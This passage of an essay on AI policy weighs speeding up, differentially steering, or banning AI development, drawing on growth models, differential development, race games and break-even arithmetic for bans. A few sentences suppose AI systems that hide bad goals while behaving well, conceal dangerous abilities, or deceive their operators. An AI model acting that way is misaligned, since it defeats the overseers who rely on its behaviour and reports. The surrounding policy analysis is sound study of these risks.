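President Trump has sided with speed, saying in late September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. His government has still accepted some precautions. It agreed with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents, and on 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The channel with China is a much smaller step than a limit on training, but it weakens the claim that the two countries cannot cooperate on AI at all.

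Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, takes a milder position. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he implied the industry does not need to slow down together and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model. That decision shows that a company can hold back a product when it sees a problem, but not that companies will do so when the delay would put them behind competitors, which is the situation a coordinated slowdown is meant to address.

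Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should risk everyone's lives on superintelligence without consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. This objection applies to presidents as well as executives. He was responding to a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the timing of superintelligence for people now alive, and to an essay by Amodei. He considers both accelerationist, though Amodei's later call to pace the frontier makes the label harder to apply to him. Accelerationists can reply that a ban also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, since AI would have cured some of them. The reply has some force, but a developer who builds superintelligence creates a new danger, while the people AI would have cured face dangers that already exist.

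### Growth and the time of perils

The most developed argument for speeding AI up starts from a concern for human survival. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) uses an economic model to examine how growth affects the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An earlier draft with the same title (Aschenbrenner, 2019) sets out the model in full.

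In the model, people work either on consumption or on safety, which includes things like pandemic control and more reliable locks on nuclear weapons. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

risk = *k* × *C*^ε ÷ *H*^β

where *C* is total consumption, *H* is total safety output and *k* is a constant. The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β (beta) how strongly safety lowers it. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably the larger, because both the economy and the danger have grown over the past century although people now spend more on safety. In his simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling both consumption and safety raises the yearly risk by about 7 percent. People must therefore devote a growing share of their effort to safety if the risk is to fall.

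Getting richer leads people in the model to move work from consumption to safety, even if they care little about the distant future. Each extra dollar of consumption adds less to a person's happiness than the one before, while an extra year of life becomes more valuable because there is more to enjoy in it. The simulation starts from a society where a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption (for example, $80,000 for someone who consumes $20,000). Under the model's assumptions, doubling consumption to $40,000 raises the value of that year to about $260,000.

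The risk therefore rises, peaks and falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period a "time of perils", when humanity is rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Humanity has to get through this period to survive in the long run, because a yearly risk that never falls will eventually bring a catastrophe. Stopping all growth near the peak would keep the risk high.

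In Aschenbrenner's simulation, today's risk is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has a 19.3 percent chance of long-run survival. He then raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year for 30 years, which speeds up the economy because more people produce more ideas. The risk climbs faster at first. But people become rich and turn to safety sooner, so the total risk over all time is smaller and the chance of survival rises to 20.8 percent. Even hundreds of years later, someone looking at the data would still conclude that faster growth had made the world more dangerous.

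A temporary boom has the opposite effect, because the protection in the model comes from lasting wealth. If population grows at 2 percent for 40 years and then not at all for the next 40, nobody ends up permanently richer, and the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points.

### What the growth result depends on

The argument for speeding AI up assumes that safety research is productive enough to keep up with the danger. If it isn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed, a case that Aschenbrenner calls "surprisingly possible". The argument also assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls quickly enough as people grow richer, which most estimates support. This second assumption can also support caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) observes that under standard economic assumptions a richer society will accept slower growth in exchange for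 safety.

The hardest assumption to defend is that humanity chooses its safety spending as if it were one sensible planner. The researcher Carl Shulman objected to it in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner presented his draft. Shulman points out that such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons and would have prepared for COVID-19 after the earlier SARS outbreak. Real governments and companies bear only a small part of the harm they risk, and may take dangerous steps for fear of falling behind, however rich they are. If they could overcome these problems, the world could be both rich and very safe, but otherwise more wealth may not help.

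In the follow-up paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Aschenbrenner and the Oxford economist Trammell accept that bad enough policy could reverse the result. They also warn that their paper is not an argument against regulation, and mention that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as one. In their model, growth brings safety partly because it leads rich societies to regulate severely sooner, so an accelerationist who opposes all regulation cannot rely on the model.

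The follow-up also distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from existing technologies, such as nuclear arsenals, and lasts as long as people live with them. Transition risk comes from developing new ones. If policy stays the same and the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power *z*, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*z* but halves the time each stage takes. The total risk is therefore multiplied by 2^(*z* − 1). If *z* is 0, all the risk is state risk and doubling the speed halves it. If *z* is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because people run the same dangerous experiments sooner. If *z* is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

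Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* applies the model to AI and argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, finishing them in five years instead of 20 shortens the time exposed to danger. This holds only if *z* is below 1. A commenter on the forum post compared the problem to running through the rain. A runner gets less wet because the drops keep falling, but speed would not help if they hung motionless in the air. For AI, *z* could well be above 1, since developers who hurry have less time to learn from one system before they build the next. Even then, sensible policy can make speed safer by adding precautions in response to the greater danger, but this again relies on governments behaving well.

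A newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate can still have an upper limit where faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it offers little guidance on whether AI companies are now moving too slowly or too fast.

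The benefits of faster growth may also come too late. In Aschenbrenner's simulation they take centuries to appear, and one defender of the model conceded on the forum that they would never come if AI brought the decisive danger within 50 to 100 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly argues that if an advanced AI's values become fixed before people recognise the danger, people may never take the precautions that their wealth would have paid for.

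The result also concerns growth in general rather than AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their simplest result applies only when everything that affects the risk speeds up equally. In one of their examples, protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Faster capability research would resemble this example if safety research takes time that more money and chips cannot shorten. Someone who accepts the growth model has reason to want a richer world but could still want AI to arrive more slowly.

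## The case for advancing safety work and holding back the rest

Supporters of differential research want to change the schedule of protection, which is fixed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. They claim that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the speed. People who have a vaccine before anyone can engineer the virus are safer than people who face the virus first, whether the technologies arrive over five years or fifty.

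### From nanobots to superintelligence

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named this idea "differential technological development". He thought nobody could fully enforce a ban in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, at least on a technology that needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a tiny robot that copies itself in the wild. He argued that governments have more control over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over the order in which technologies are developed. They should therefore "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that reduce the hazards of others.

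Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnological weapons in place before many independent powers could build the weapons, although Bill Joy had rejected this kind of shield. In biology, Bostrom favoured research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and wanted to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

In the paper that introduced differential development, he also listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, although most supporters of the idea now want to delay it. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the time between the first destructive nanobots and a working defence. Getting nanotechnology first, he argued, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

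Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute responds to this passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also suspects that people classify technologies by whichever danger is in the news. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about superintelligence, and today it is the reverse. He doesn't dismiss Bostrom's old view, though, and has come to think it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate defences, which he finds unsettling.

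Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, traces the practice back more than two thousand years to the Mohists, a Chinese school of the Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* credits the concept to a 2014 book by Bostrom, although the 2002 paper already contains it. Sandberg builds on Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If this is true, most policies can change only the order in which capabilities arrive. Sandberg thinks this order is often a matter of chance. Sailors crossed oceans before anyone had vaccines, but he sees no strong reason why vaccines could not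 have come first, which would have spared the peoples of the Americas enormous epidemics.

The conjecture makes an exception for a world in which research effectively ceases, and a Butlerian ban that worked would create such a world, at least in AI. The conjecture therefore counts against bans only when combined with Sandberg's historical claim that none of the bans he examined was watertight.

Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies, such as electronic locks on nuclear weapons, change the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing it. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide the same benefit with less danger. In AI, researchers can try to give a system safe goals, engineers can secure the computers and laboratories it might attack, and companies can sell the narrower Tool AI that Aguirre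 recommends instead of a general agent.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a rival to effective accelerationism called "d/acc". He proposed it in his essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism* describes the essay as a reply to Andreessen from someone who agrees that technology is good but thinks it matters enormously which technologies people accelerate. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

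Buterin's d/acc mainly adds decentralisation to Bostrom's version. A government or company that alone controls a defence can turn it against everyone else, so Buterin wants to spread power widely enough to prevent this. That requirement changes which technologies qualify. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance because it makes rules easier to enforce, though he hoped citizens would be able to monitor those running it. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Someone who accepts d/acc has reason to agree with Nielsen, unless the surveillance comes with strong protection against abuse.

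Buterin (2025) reviewed the idea a year later in *Vitalik's new article*, having added restraints to the acceleration. According to Coinlive, he proposed legal liability for the people who use, supply and develop AI, and a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" through industrial hardware. Speeding up defence is the more popular half of differential research, since it gives grants to some people without taking anything from others. Buterin's additions suggest that he did not expect faster defence to be enough by itself.

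### Why order can matter more than speed

Suppose researchers must complete 20 units of safety research to make a powerful AI system safe, and 30 units of capability research to make it dangerous. Whether they finish the safety research first depends on how many units of each they complete per year.

| Policy | Safety units a year | Capability units a year | Safety ready | Danger arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
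| Present course | 1 | 3 | Year 20 | Year 10 |
| Everything twice as fast | 2 | 6 | Year 10 | Year 5 |
| Everything half as fast | 0.5 | 1.5 | Year 40 | Year 20 |
| Differential research | 2 | 2 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
| Total ban, with secret capability work | 0 | 0.3 | Never | Year 100 |

Safety work finishes before capability work whenever the capability rate is less than one and a half times the safety rate. Doubling or halving both rates changes when the two finish, but not which finishes first. Supporters of differential research therefore see little benefit in speeding up or slowing down all AI research equally.

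The total ban delays the danger by 90 years, far longer than any other policy in the table. People alive today would benefit from that, and a later generation might use the time to think of something better. But if nobody does, the secret researchers finish in year 100 with no safety research to draw on.

A ban that exempted safety research would do best. If safety research advanced 1 unit a year and secret capability work advanced 0.3, safety would be ready in year 20 and the danger would arrive in year 100. This policy would be an extreme form of differential research rather than a Butlerian ban, and it would require officials to distinguish safety research from capability research.

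The example leaves out a lot. Nobody knows how many units either task needs, or whether AI safety work can ever be finished. A safety method also protects nobody until people use it. Sandberg recounts that the United States ordered locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the military resented them and may have kept the codes set to all zeros for years.

The most serious omission is that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study. Suppose they can complete the first 15 units with the systems they have, but the last 5 require a system that takes 25 units of capability research to build. If safety and capability research each proceed at 2 units a year, the safety researchers finish their first 15 units halfway through year 8, then wait until the middle of year 13 for a suitable system. They finish at the end of year 15, when the danger arrives, so differential research loses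 its advantage.

In this version, whether safety is ready before the danger arrives depends entirely on the pace of capability research once the suitable system exists. If developers slow it to 1 unit a year at that point, the danger arrives two and a half years after safety is ready. An earlier delay only moves both dates back. A ban is worse, even with an exemption for safety research, because the safety researchers never get the system they need. The secret developers might eventually build one, but they would be unlikely to let inspectors study it.

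AI companies make a similar argument for continuing to build better systems. Nielsen agrees with them about the narrow problem of aligning a particular system, which means giving it goals that suit its makers. But he warns that the same work will probably lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned, including some controlled by people who don't care about aligning them. Even if safety research needs advanced systems, it doesn't follow that every company should race to build them, since a few closely guarded ones might be enough to study.

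### Whether money can speed up safety

Differential research also depends on someone being able to speed up safety work. Governments have sped up technologies before. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, but he considers them poor precedents, because a superpower paid for each out of fear of a rival. He considers solar power a better precedent. Governments and companies supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of a panel fell by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubled.

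More money would probably advance safety research too. Early work in a neglected field tends to yield more discoveries for the same effort than later work does. A project may also need only one willing funder, so if nine out of ten foundations wrongly reject a useful safety project, it still goes ahead. Restraint, however, can fail if just one laboratory misjudges a dangerous experiment and runs it, even if all the others abstain. Sandberg sees this as a reason to prefer speeding up protection to holding back dangerous work.

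He also sets conditions for success, and AI safety meets some of them poorly. A protective technology should act directly on the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and engineers should already have a standard method to improve. New quantum-resistant encryption meets all three conditions. Mathematicians know roughly what a quantum computer could do to current encryption, and they can attack a proposed replacement for years before anyone relies on it.

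Researchers aligning AI have no comparable test. As supporters of a ban point out, a system that behaves well may have good goals or may be waiting for an opportunity to pursue bad ones. Doubling the budget might therefore double the number of papers without doubling safety. That is a reason to spend some of the money on better tests, but only a weak reason not to spend it at all, since the sums would be small next to what companies spend on capability.

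### Telling the two kinds of research apart

Critics object that nobody can advance safety without also advancing capability. Their best example is training from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model, and the model is then trained to give the kind of answer they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom were motivated by safety, published an influential version of the method in 2017 as a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down.

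The method proved commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had used the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and that people preferred this model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, and the race among AI companies intensified. Nielsen and others argue that some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer and may have done harm overall.

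The safety gain is harder to judge. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant that training from human feedback may make models easier to use, but doubt that it could ever prevent the destruction of humanity. For example, this training does not ensure that a model's goals will carry over to situations unlike those in its training. If they are right, the method improved capability a lot and safety only modestly. But companies had strong reasons to make their models follow instructions, and would probably have found another way to do it within a few years.

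*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of ability into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on safety tests followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". But general capability had little to do with scores on tests of social bias, and more capable models got worse safety scores on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

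These results give only limited support to the claim that safety and capability research are inseparable. Many tests fail to separate the two, which is a fault in the tests, but some succeed. The results also suggest that safety funding does more good on problems that stay the same or get worse as models improve, because capability researchers will solve the others without help.

Safety research can come first without being completely separate from capability research. In the invented example, suppose each unit of safety research also produces *k* units of capability research as a by-product. With 2 units a year of each, safety still comes first if *k* is below 0.5. If developers also stop all deliberate capability research, *k* can be as high as 1.5. Above that, the 20 units of safety research would produce more than 30 units of capability research, so danger would arrive first however the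 work was divided. The objection therefore holds for safety research with large by-products, which may include training from human feedback, but not for work such as testing whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, which can reveal a danger and adds little to the product.

A broader version of the objection is that even experts are often wrong about which technologies will protect people. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to develop stealth aircraft. Nielsen adds cases that people still dispute. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country with one can attack others with less fear of retaliation. Some of his acquaintances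 think a direct link between brains and computers would obviously protect people from AI, while others think it would obviously expose them to control by companies or governments.

Sandberg replies that people can judge some technologies well enough, particularly when danger is part of what defines them or when they improve in small steps. Physicists knew that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one before they had built any. But he says the method works worst for general-purpose technologies, whose many indirect effects nobody can predict. AI is the clearest example. It is therefore harder to say whether an advance in AI is good or bad overall than whether a particular safeguard would stop a particular harm.

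### What the market pays for

Nielsen's account of markets explains why the balance between safety and capability is unlikely to correct itself. He argues that companies supply safety well when a product's dangers are obvious and quickly affect the customer. The Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after three of the planes crashed within a year, and rival manufacturers soon learned to build far safer aircraft. He calls this feedback the "safety loop".

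The loop works badly for externalities and for harms that are slow to appear, spread thinly over many people, or hard to measure. The risk of extinction from AI has most of these features. Customers notice when a chatbot gives a rude or useless answer, and they can switch to a competitor. But they can't tell which company's research has made a catastrophe in ten years slightly more likely, and the catastrophe would hurt them just as much if they had bought from someone else.

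Companies therefore have a motive to fund the safety research that also improves their products, which is the kind that advances capabilities most. They have much less reason to fund the rest. Companies that call themselves safety-minded are under the same pressure, and some that began that way ended up racing their competitors. So the growth of safety spending inside AI companies is poor evidence that safety is catching up, because the total doesn't show which kind of research the money funds.

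Nielsen suggests several ways to change the incentives, including a tax on risky technologies and a venture fund for protective ones. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, and compares them to a front-door lock, which is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He notes that public opposition may have blocked or delayed some nuclear technologies simply by making them expensive to develop. Advocates of differential research can apply the same kind of pressure to the most dangerous work without trying to stop a whole field.

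### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety research could be harmful even if it did nothing to advance AI capabilities. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so a kind bystander refuses. The corresponding argument about AI, which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025, has four premises.

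1. An AI system will at some point fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion few will accept, and invite readers to find the faulty premise. They don't extend the argument to safety in general, since sterilising one scalpel, for example, does not make the next one more dangerous.

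The three philosophers defend the premise that failure is certain by pointing out that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an inspector, a programmer or an off switch. Precision also gets harder as the target shrinks, whereas causing damage takes no precision. AI could help improve the safeguards, but they would sometimes fall behind the dangers, and one such period might be enough for failure. A risk of 1 percent a year does add up to 63 percent over a century. But if the yearly risk halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 18 percent. Failure is certain only if the risk does not fall fast enough, and the philosophers give reasons to fear this but do not show that it will happen.

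However, the argument can still hold when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and lead everyone to abandon AI, while a safety measure would prevent that failure but leave some chance of a later one that kills all eight billion. The measure would reduce expected deaths only if that chance is below 1 in 800,000.

This calculation holds only if the early failure ends the climb. A climber with broken bones stops, but AI developers might fix the fault and carry on, and then the world would suffer the small disaster without avoiding the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the similar case of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Nobody would refuse to save the village because the first attack would then be bigger. They reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming in any event, and that safe-looking AI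 may attract money and bring the catastrophe forward, though they concede that the balance in such cases is complicated.

A better comparison of using and withholding the safety measure relies on three quantities. Let *f* be the chance of the later catastrophe if development continues without the measure, *r* the chance that an early disaster would stop development for good, and *d* the amount by which the measure lowers the chance of the later catastrophe. Leaving aside the 10,000 deaths in the early disaster, withholding the measure saves lives on average only if *r* × *f* is greater than *d*. If *f* is 10 percent and *r* is 5 percent, the early disaster would lower the later risk by half a percentage point. A safety measure that cut the later risk from 10 percent to 9 would lower it by twice as much and also save the 10,000 people. A measure that taught researchers nothing about stronger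 systems would lower the later risk by less than the disaster would.

*AI Survival Stories* gives some evidence about *r*. It describes a future in which a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030, nobody sees a need to intervene, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Disasters have sometimes changed policy, and the crash of the *Hindenburg* ended the development of airships. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and no country has banned engines or roads in response. No accident has held a technology back for a thousand years, which is the paper's timescale. Sterri and Skjelbred also worry that companies would present a small accident as a fault they could repair, which again suggests that *r* is low.

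The premise that safety measures let AI become more capable is true only of some measures. It holds for a filter that prevents small accidents and so keeps customers and investors happy. It does not hold for a pause, which keeps capability low, as one reader objected under the abstract on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. A test that reveals a dangerous ability may also persuade developers to stop sooner than they would have. The argument therefore counts against preventing accidents while capability research advances quickly, and it supports holding capability back. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

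The most useful warning in *AI Survival Stories* for differential research is that a perfectly safe system is unlikely to satisfy developers for long. If giving up a little control would bring a lot more power, they will be tempted to make the trade. In the invented example, raising the safety rate would therefore also raise the capability rate, and the order might never change. A government or an agreement among companies would have to hold the capability rate down separately.

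### Slowing the frontier in 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* attempts this from inside the industry. The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that the essay sets out three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that his company would match the commitment on evaluators.

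Both promises concern the easiest step. Evaluators can find and report dangers, but this slows capability research only if someone acts on the findings. Coordination would slow it, but no company can take that step alone. If only one developer slows down, the danger arrives at nearly the same time, and that developer may lose the advanced systems its safety researchers need to study.

If pacing applied only to training the largest systems, it would become less effective as algorithms improved, like any cap on training. An agreement meant to change the order in which safety and capability advances arrive, and not just delay them, would have to either limit some research on algorithms as well or use the delay to finish safety work that would not otherwise have been ready.

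Timing is also difficult. If safety researchers need advanced systems, the best time to slow down is when systems are advanced enough for researchers to learn from but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows whether such a period exists, or how anyone would recognise it. The evaluators could help, since they would see systems before the public does. They would need the authority to declare that the time had come, and companies would need to agree in advance to act on that judgment.

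## How a ban could raise the risk it is meant to lower

Critics think a Butlerian ban could make a catastrophe more likely. Careful researchers might obey the law while careless ones carried on. The ban would close the laboratories of Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators watch them work, and the remaining research might move into secrecy, where outsiders could not see or learn from its mistakes. Better chips and methods might pile up unused and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the ban ended. Safety research would stop too. Society would also gradually lose the experts it needs to detect violations and judge when it can safely lift the ban.

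A ban could have all of these effects and still lower the risk, if it prevented enough dangerous work.

### A break-even test

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build powerful AI openly. Let *c* be the chance that somebody breaches the ban and builds it anyway, and let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if that happens. If developers would certainly build it without a ban, the risk is *p* without the ban and *c* × *q* with it. The ban therefore raises the risk only if *c* is greater than *p* ÷ *q*.

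| *p* | *q* | Ban backfires if *c* exceeds | Same limit if *q* were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% | 95% |

The last column shows the worst case for a ban, in which every breach ends in catastrophe. Even then, someone who puts *p* at 95 percent should expect a ban to help unless a breach is almost certain. Someone who puts *p* at 2 percent has much more reason to fear a ban, because illegal development could be up to fifty times as dangerous as open development.

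Much of the dispute over bans is therefore about *p*, the risk of catastrophe under open development. Two people might agree that a ban has a 30 percent chance of being breached and that a breach would have a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which puts the risk under a ban at 15 percent. If one thinks open development carries a 10 percent risk and the other 20 percent, the first should oppose the ban and the second should support it. Yudkowsky and Soares put *p* close to 1, so for them a ban can hardly raise the risk. Katja Grace reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the median AI researcher in a survey gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would destroy humanity. At those odds, whether a ban raises or lowers the risk depends heavily on its details.

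The length of the ban matters too, because *c* grows over time. If the chance of a breach is 3 percent a year, *c* exceeds one third in the fourteenth year and reaches 60 percent after thirty. A ban that would pass the test if it lasted a decade may fail it if governments mean to keep it forever. Even so, a breach in the fourteenth year would come after thirteen years that people might not otherwise have had.

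### Careful researchers obey and careless ones go on

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, discusses an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that campaigners for slower AI would mostly slow the United States and the friendliest, most careful companies, letting reckless developers develop advanced AI first. The problem is clearest when restraint is voluntary. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* describes calls for people who fear AI to leave capability research, ideally until nobody in the field cares about the risk. Their departure might slow the field, but the people left making the decisions would be those who worry little about the risk.

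Suppose a careful developer has a 60 percent chance of building powerful AI first and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has a 40 percent chance of being first and a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. The total risk is 18 percent. If only the careful developer withdraws, the risk rises to 30 percent. But a ban would also apply to the rival. If the ban is certain to stop the careful developer and has more than a 40 percent chance of stopping the careless one, the risk falls below 18 percent.

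Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in comments on a draft of Grace's essay. Public pressure, he wrote, might lead to limits on computation only for companies that say they are building general AI. Those limits would bind the companies with safety teams but not competitors who dismiss the danger and call their products powerful tools. This is a good objection to a badly drafted rule, but it has less force against a limit based on computation, regardless of product labels, and still less against a Butlerian ban, which exempts nobody.

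Grace replies that the attitude of the person who switches on a superintelligence matters little if nobody knows how to give it acceptable values, though she still sees some value in having careful people present. Her reply is strongest when the danger is high whoever the developer is. If a careful developer would cause a catastrophe 90 percent of the time and a careless one 95 percent, replacing the careful one with the careless one changes little. If the figures are 2 percent and 20 percent, a ban that only the careful developer obeys could make a catastrophe ten times as likely by leaving the work to the careless one.

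### When a rival keeps building

Critics of restraint often compare AI development to an arms race, in which each side must build whatever the other does. Grace examines this comparison with three two-player games. In the arms race, building weapons uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other chooses. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose ten units. Each builder also loses one more unit, so neither player has a reason to build, even if the other does.

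In the "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, whether one player builds or both do. If the world survives, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The expected payoffs are as follows, with player A's first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Here each player does better by copying the other. If B builds, A loses less by building too, but if B holds back, A does better by holding back too. With these payoffs, this is true when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 percent. Below that range the game is an arms race, and above it the game is a suicide race.

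Grace stresses that she made these numbers up, and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction meant a loss of 1,000 units, a player whose rival held back would do better to hold back too at any chance of destruction above about 0.9 percent. The 90 percent threshold would not change, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. Even a fairly small risk can therefore make joint restraint stable, while a country that held back alone would still be worse off. So a ban shared by the main rivals is much less likely to backfire than a ban in one country.

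Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, reaches a similar conclusion in a 2026 essay. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence alone, 60 percent if its rival builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush therefore has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is probably more than victory is worth. A government that assumes its rival will cheat may therefore cause the race it fears.

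Carlsmith warns that real governments may not see the game this way. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever its rival does, and won't want an agreement. Grace is more hopeful that people can persuade foreign governments, since an AI that killed everyone would kill their citizens too. She also points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that they slow down together.

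Grace's more detailed model lets each player divide its effort between safety and capability. A player's chance of building AI first depends on how much effort it puts into capability relative to its rival, and each player benefits from part of the other's safety work. In her example, the rival puts no effort into safety, and a player who puts all its effort into safety lowers its chance of being first from 50 percent to zero. AI that nobody has made safe has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is also somewhat more likely than the player to misuse its victory. In the model, the player should go as slowly as possible, even though these conditions seem to favor racing.

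The reason is that half of the player's safety work also protects the rival's AI. If the risk falls in proportion to safety work, the chance of doom drops from 7 percent to 3.5 percent, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace says the model is probably not very good, and she claims only that the choice between speeding up and slowing down is far from obvious. The example also supports differential research more than a ban. If the law stopped safety research as well, the player would give up the race without making the rival's AI any safer.

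### Work in secret

Researchers who defy a ban in secret can't publish their near misses or ask outsiders to test a system, and their employers have good reason to hide accidents. Carlsmith recalls that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the convention against such weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. An illegal AI laboratory might likewise hide that a system had deceived its operators, so other laboratories would repeat the mistake.

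This mechanism raises *q*, but hiding also makes a secret project harder to complete, which lowers *c*. A laboratory that must conceal its electricity use, buy chips through intermediaries and recruit only people it trusts will probably work more slowly than a public company. If secrecy doubled *q* but halved *c*, the two effects would cancel out. The objection is therefore strongest when the work needs few chips and few people, because hiding it then does little to hinder it.

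AI companies already keep many of their methods from competitors, so AI research is not fully open even without a ban. But users and outside researchers can examine some of the companies' systems, and employees can warn the public without confessing to a crime, as someone doing banned research would have to.

Governments can also limit what researchers publish without leaving them unsupervised. In the 1940s, physicists who feared helping German nuclear research sent papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery, but asked the journals to delay publication. Leo Szilard suggested paying scientists who gave up public credit, and circulating important papers among a small group. Grace includes a similar arrangement in her list of ways to slow AI. Such a group could keep dangerous methods from rivals while letting trusted colleagues find mistakes, but a Butlerian ban would leave no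 lawful researchers to form one.

### Overhang

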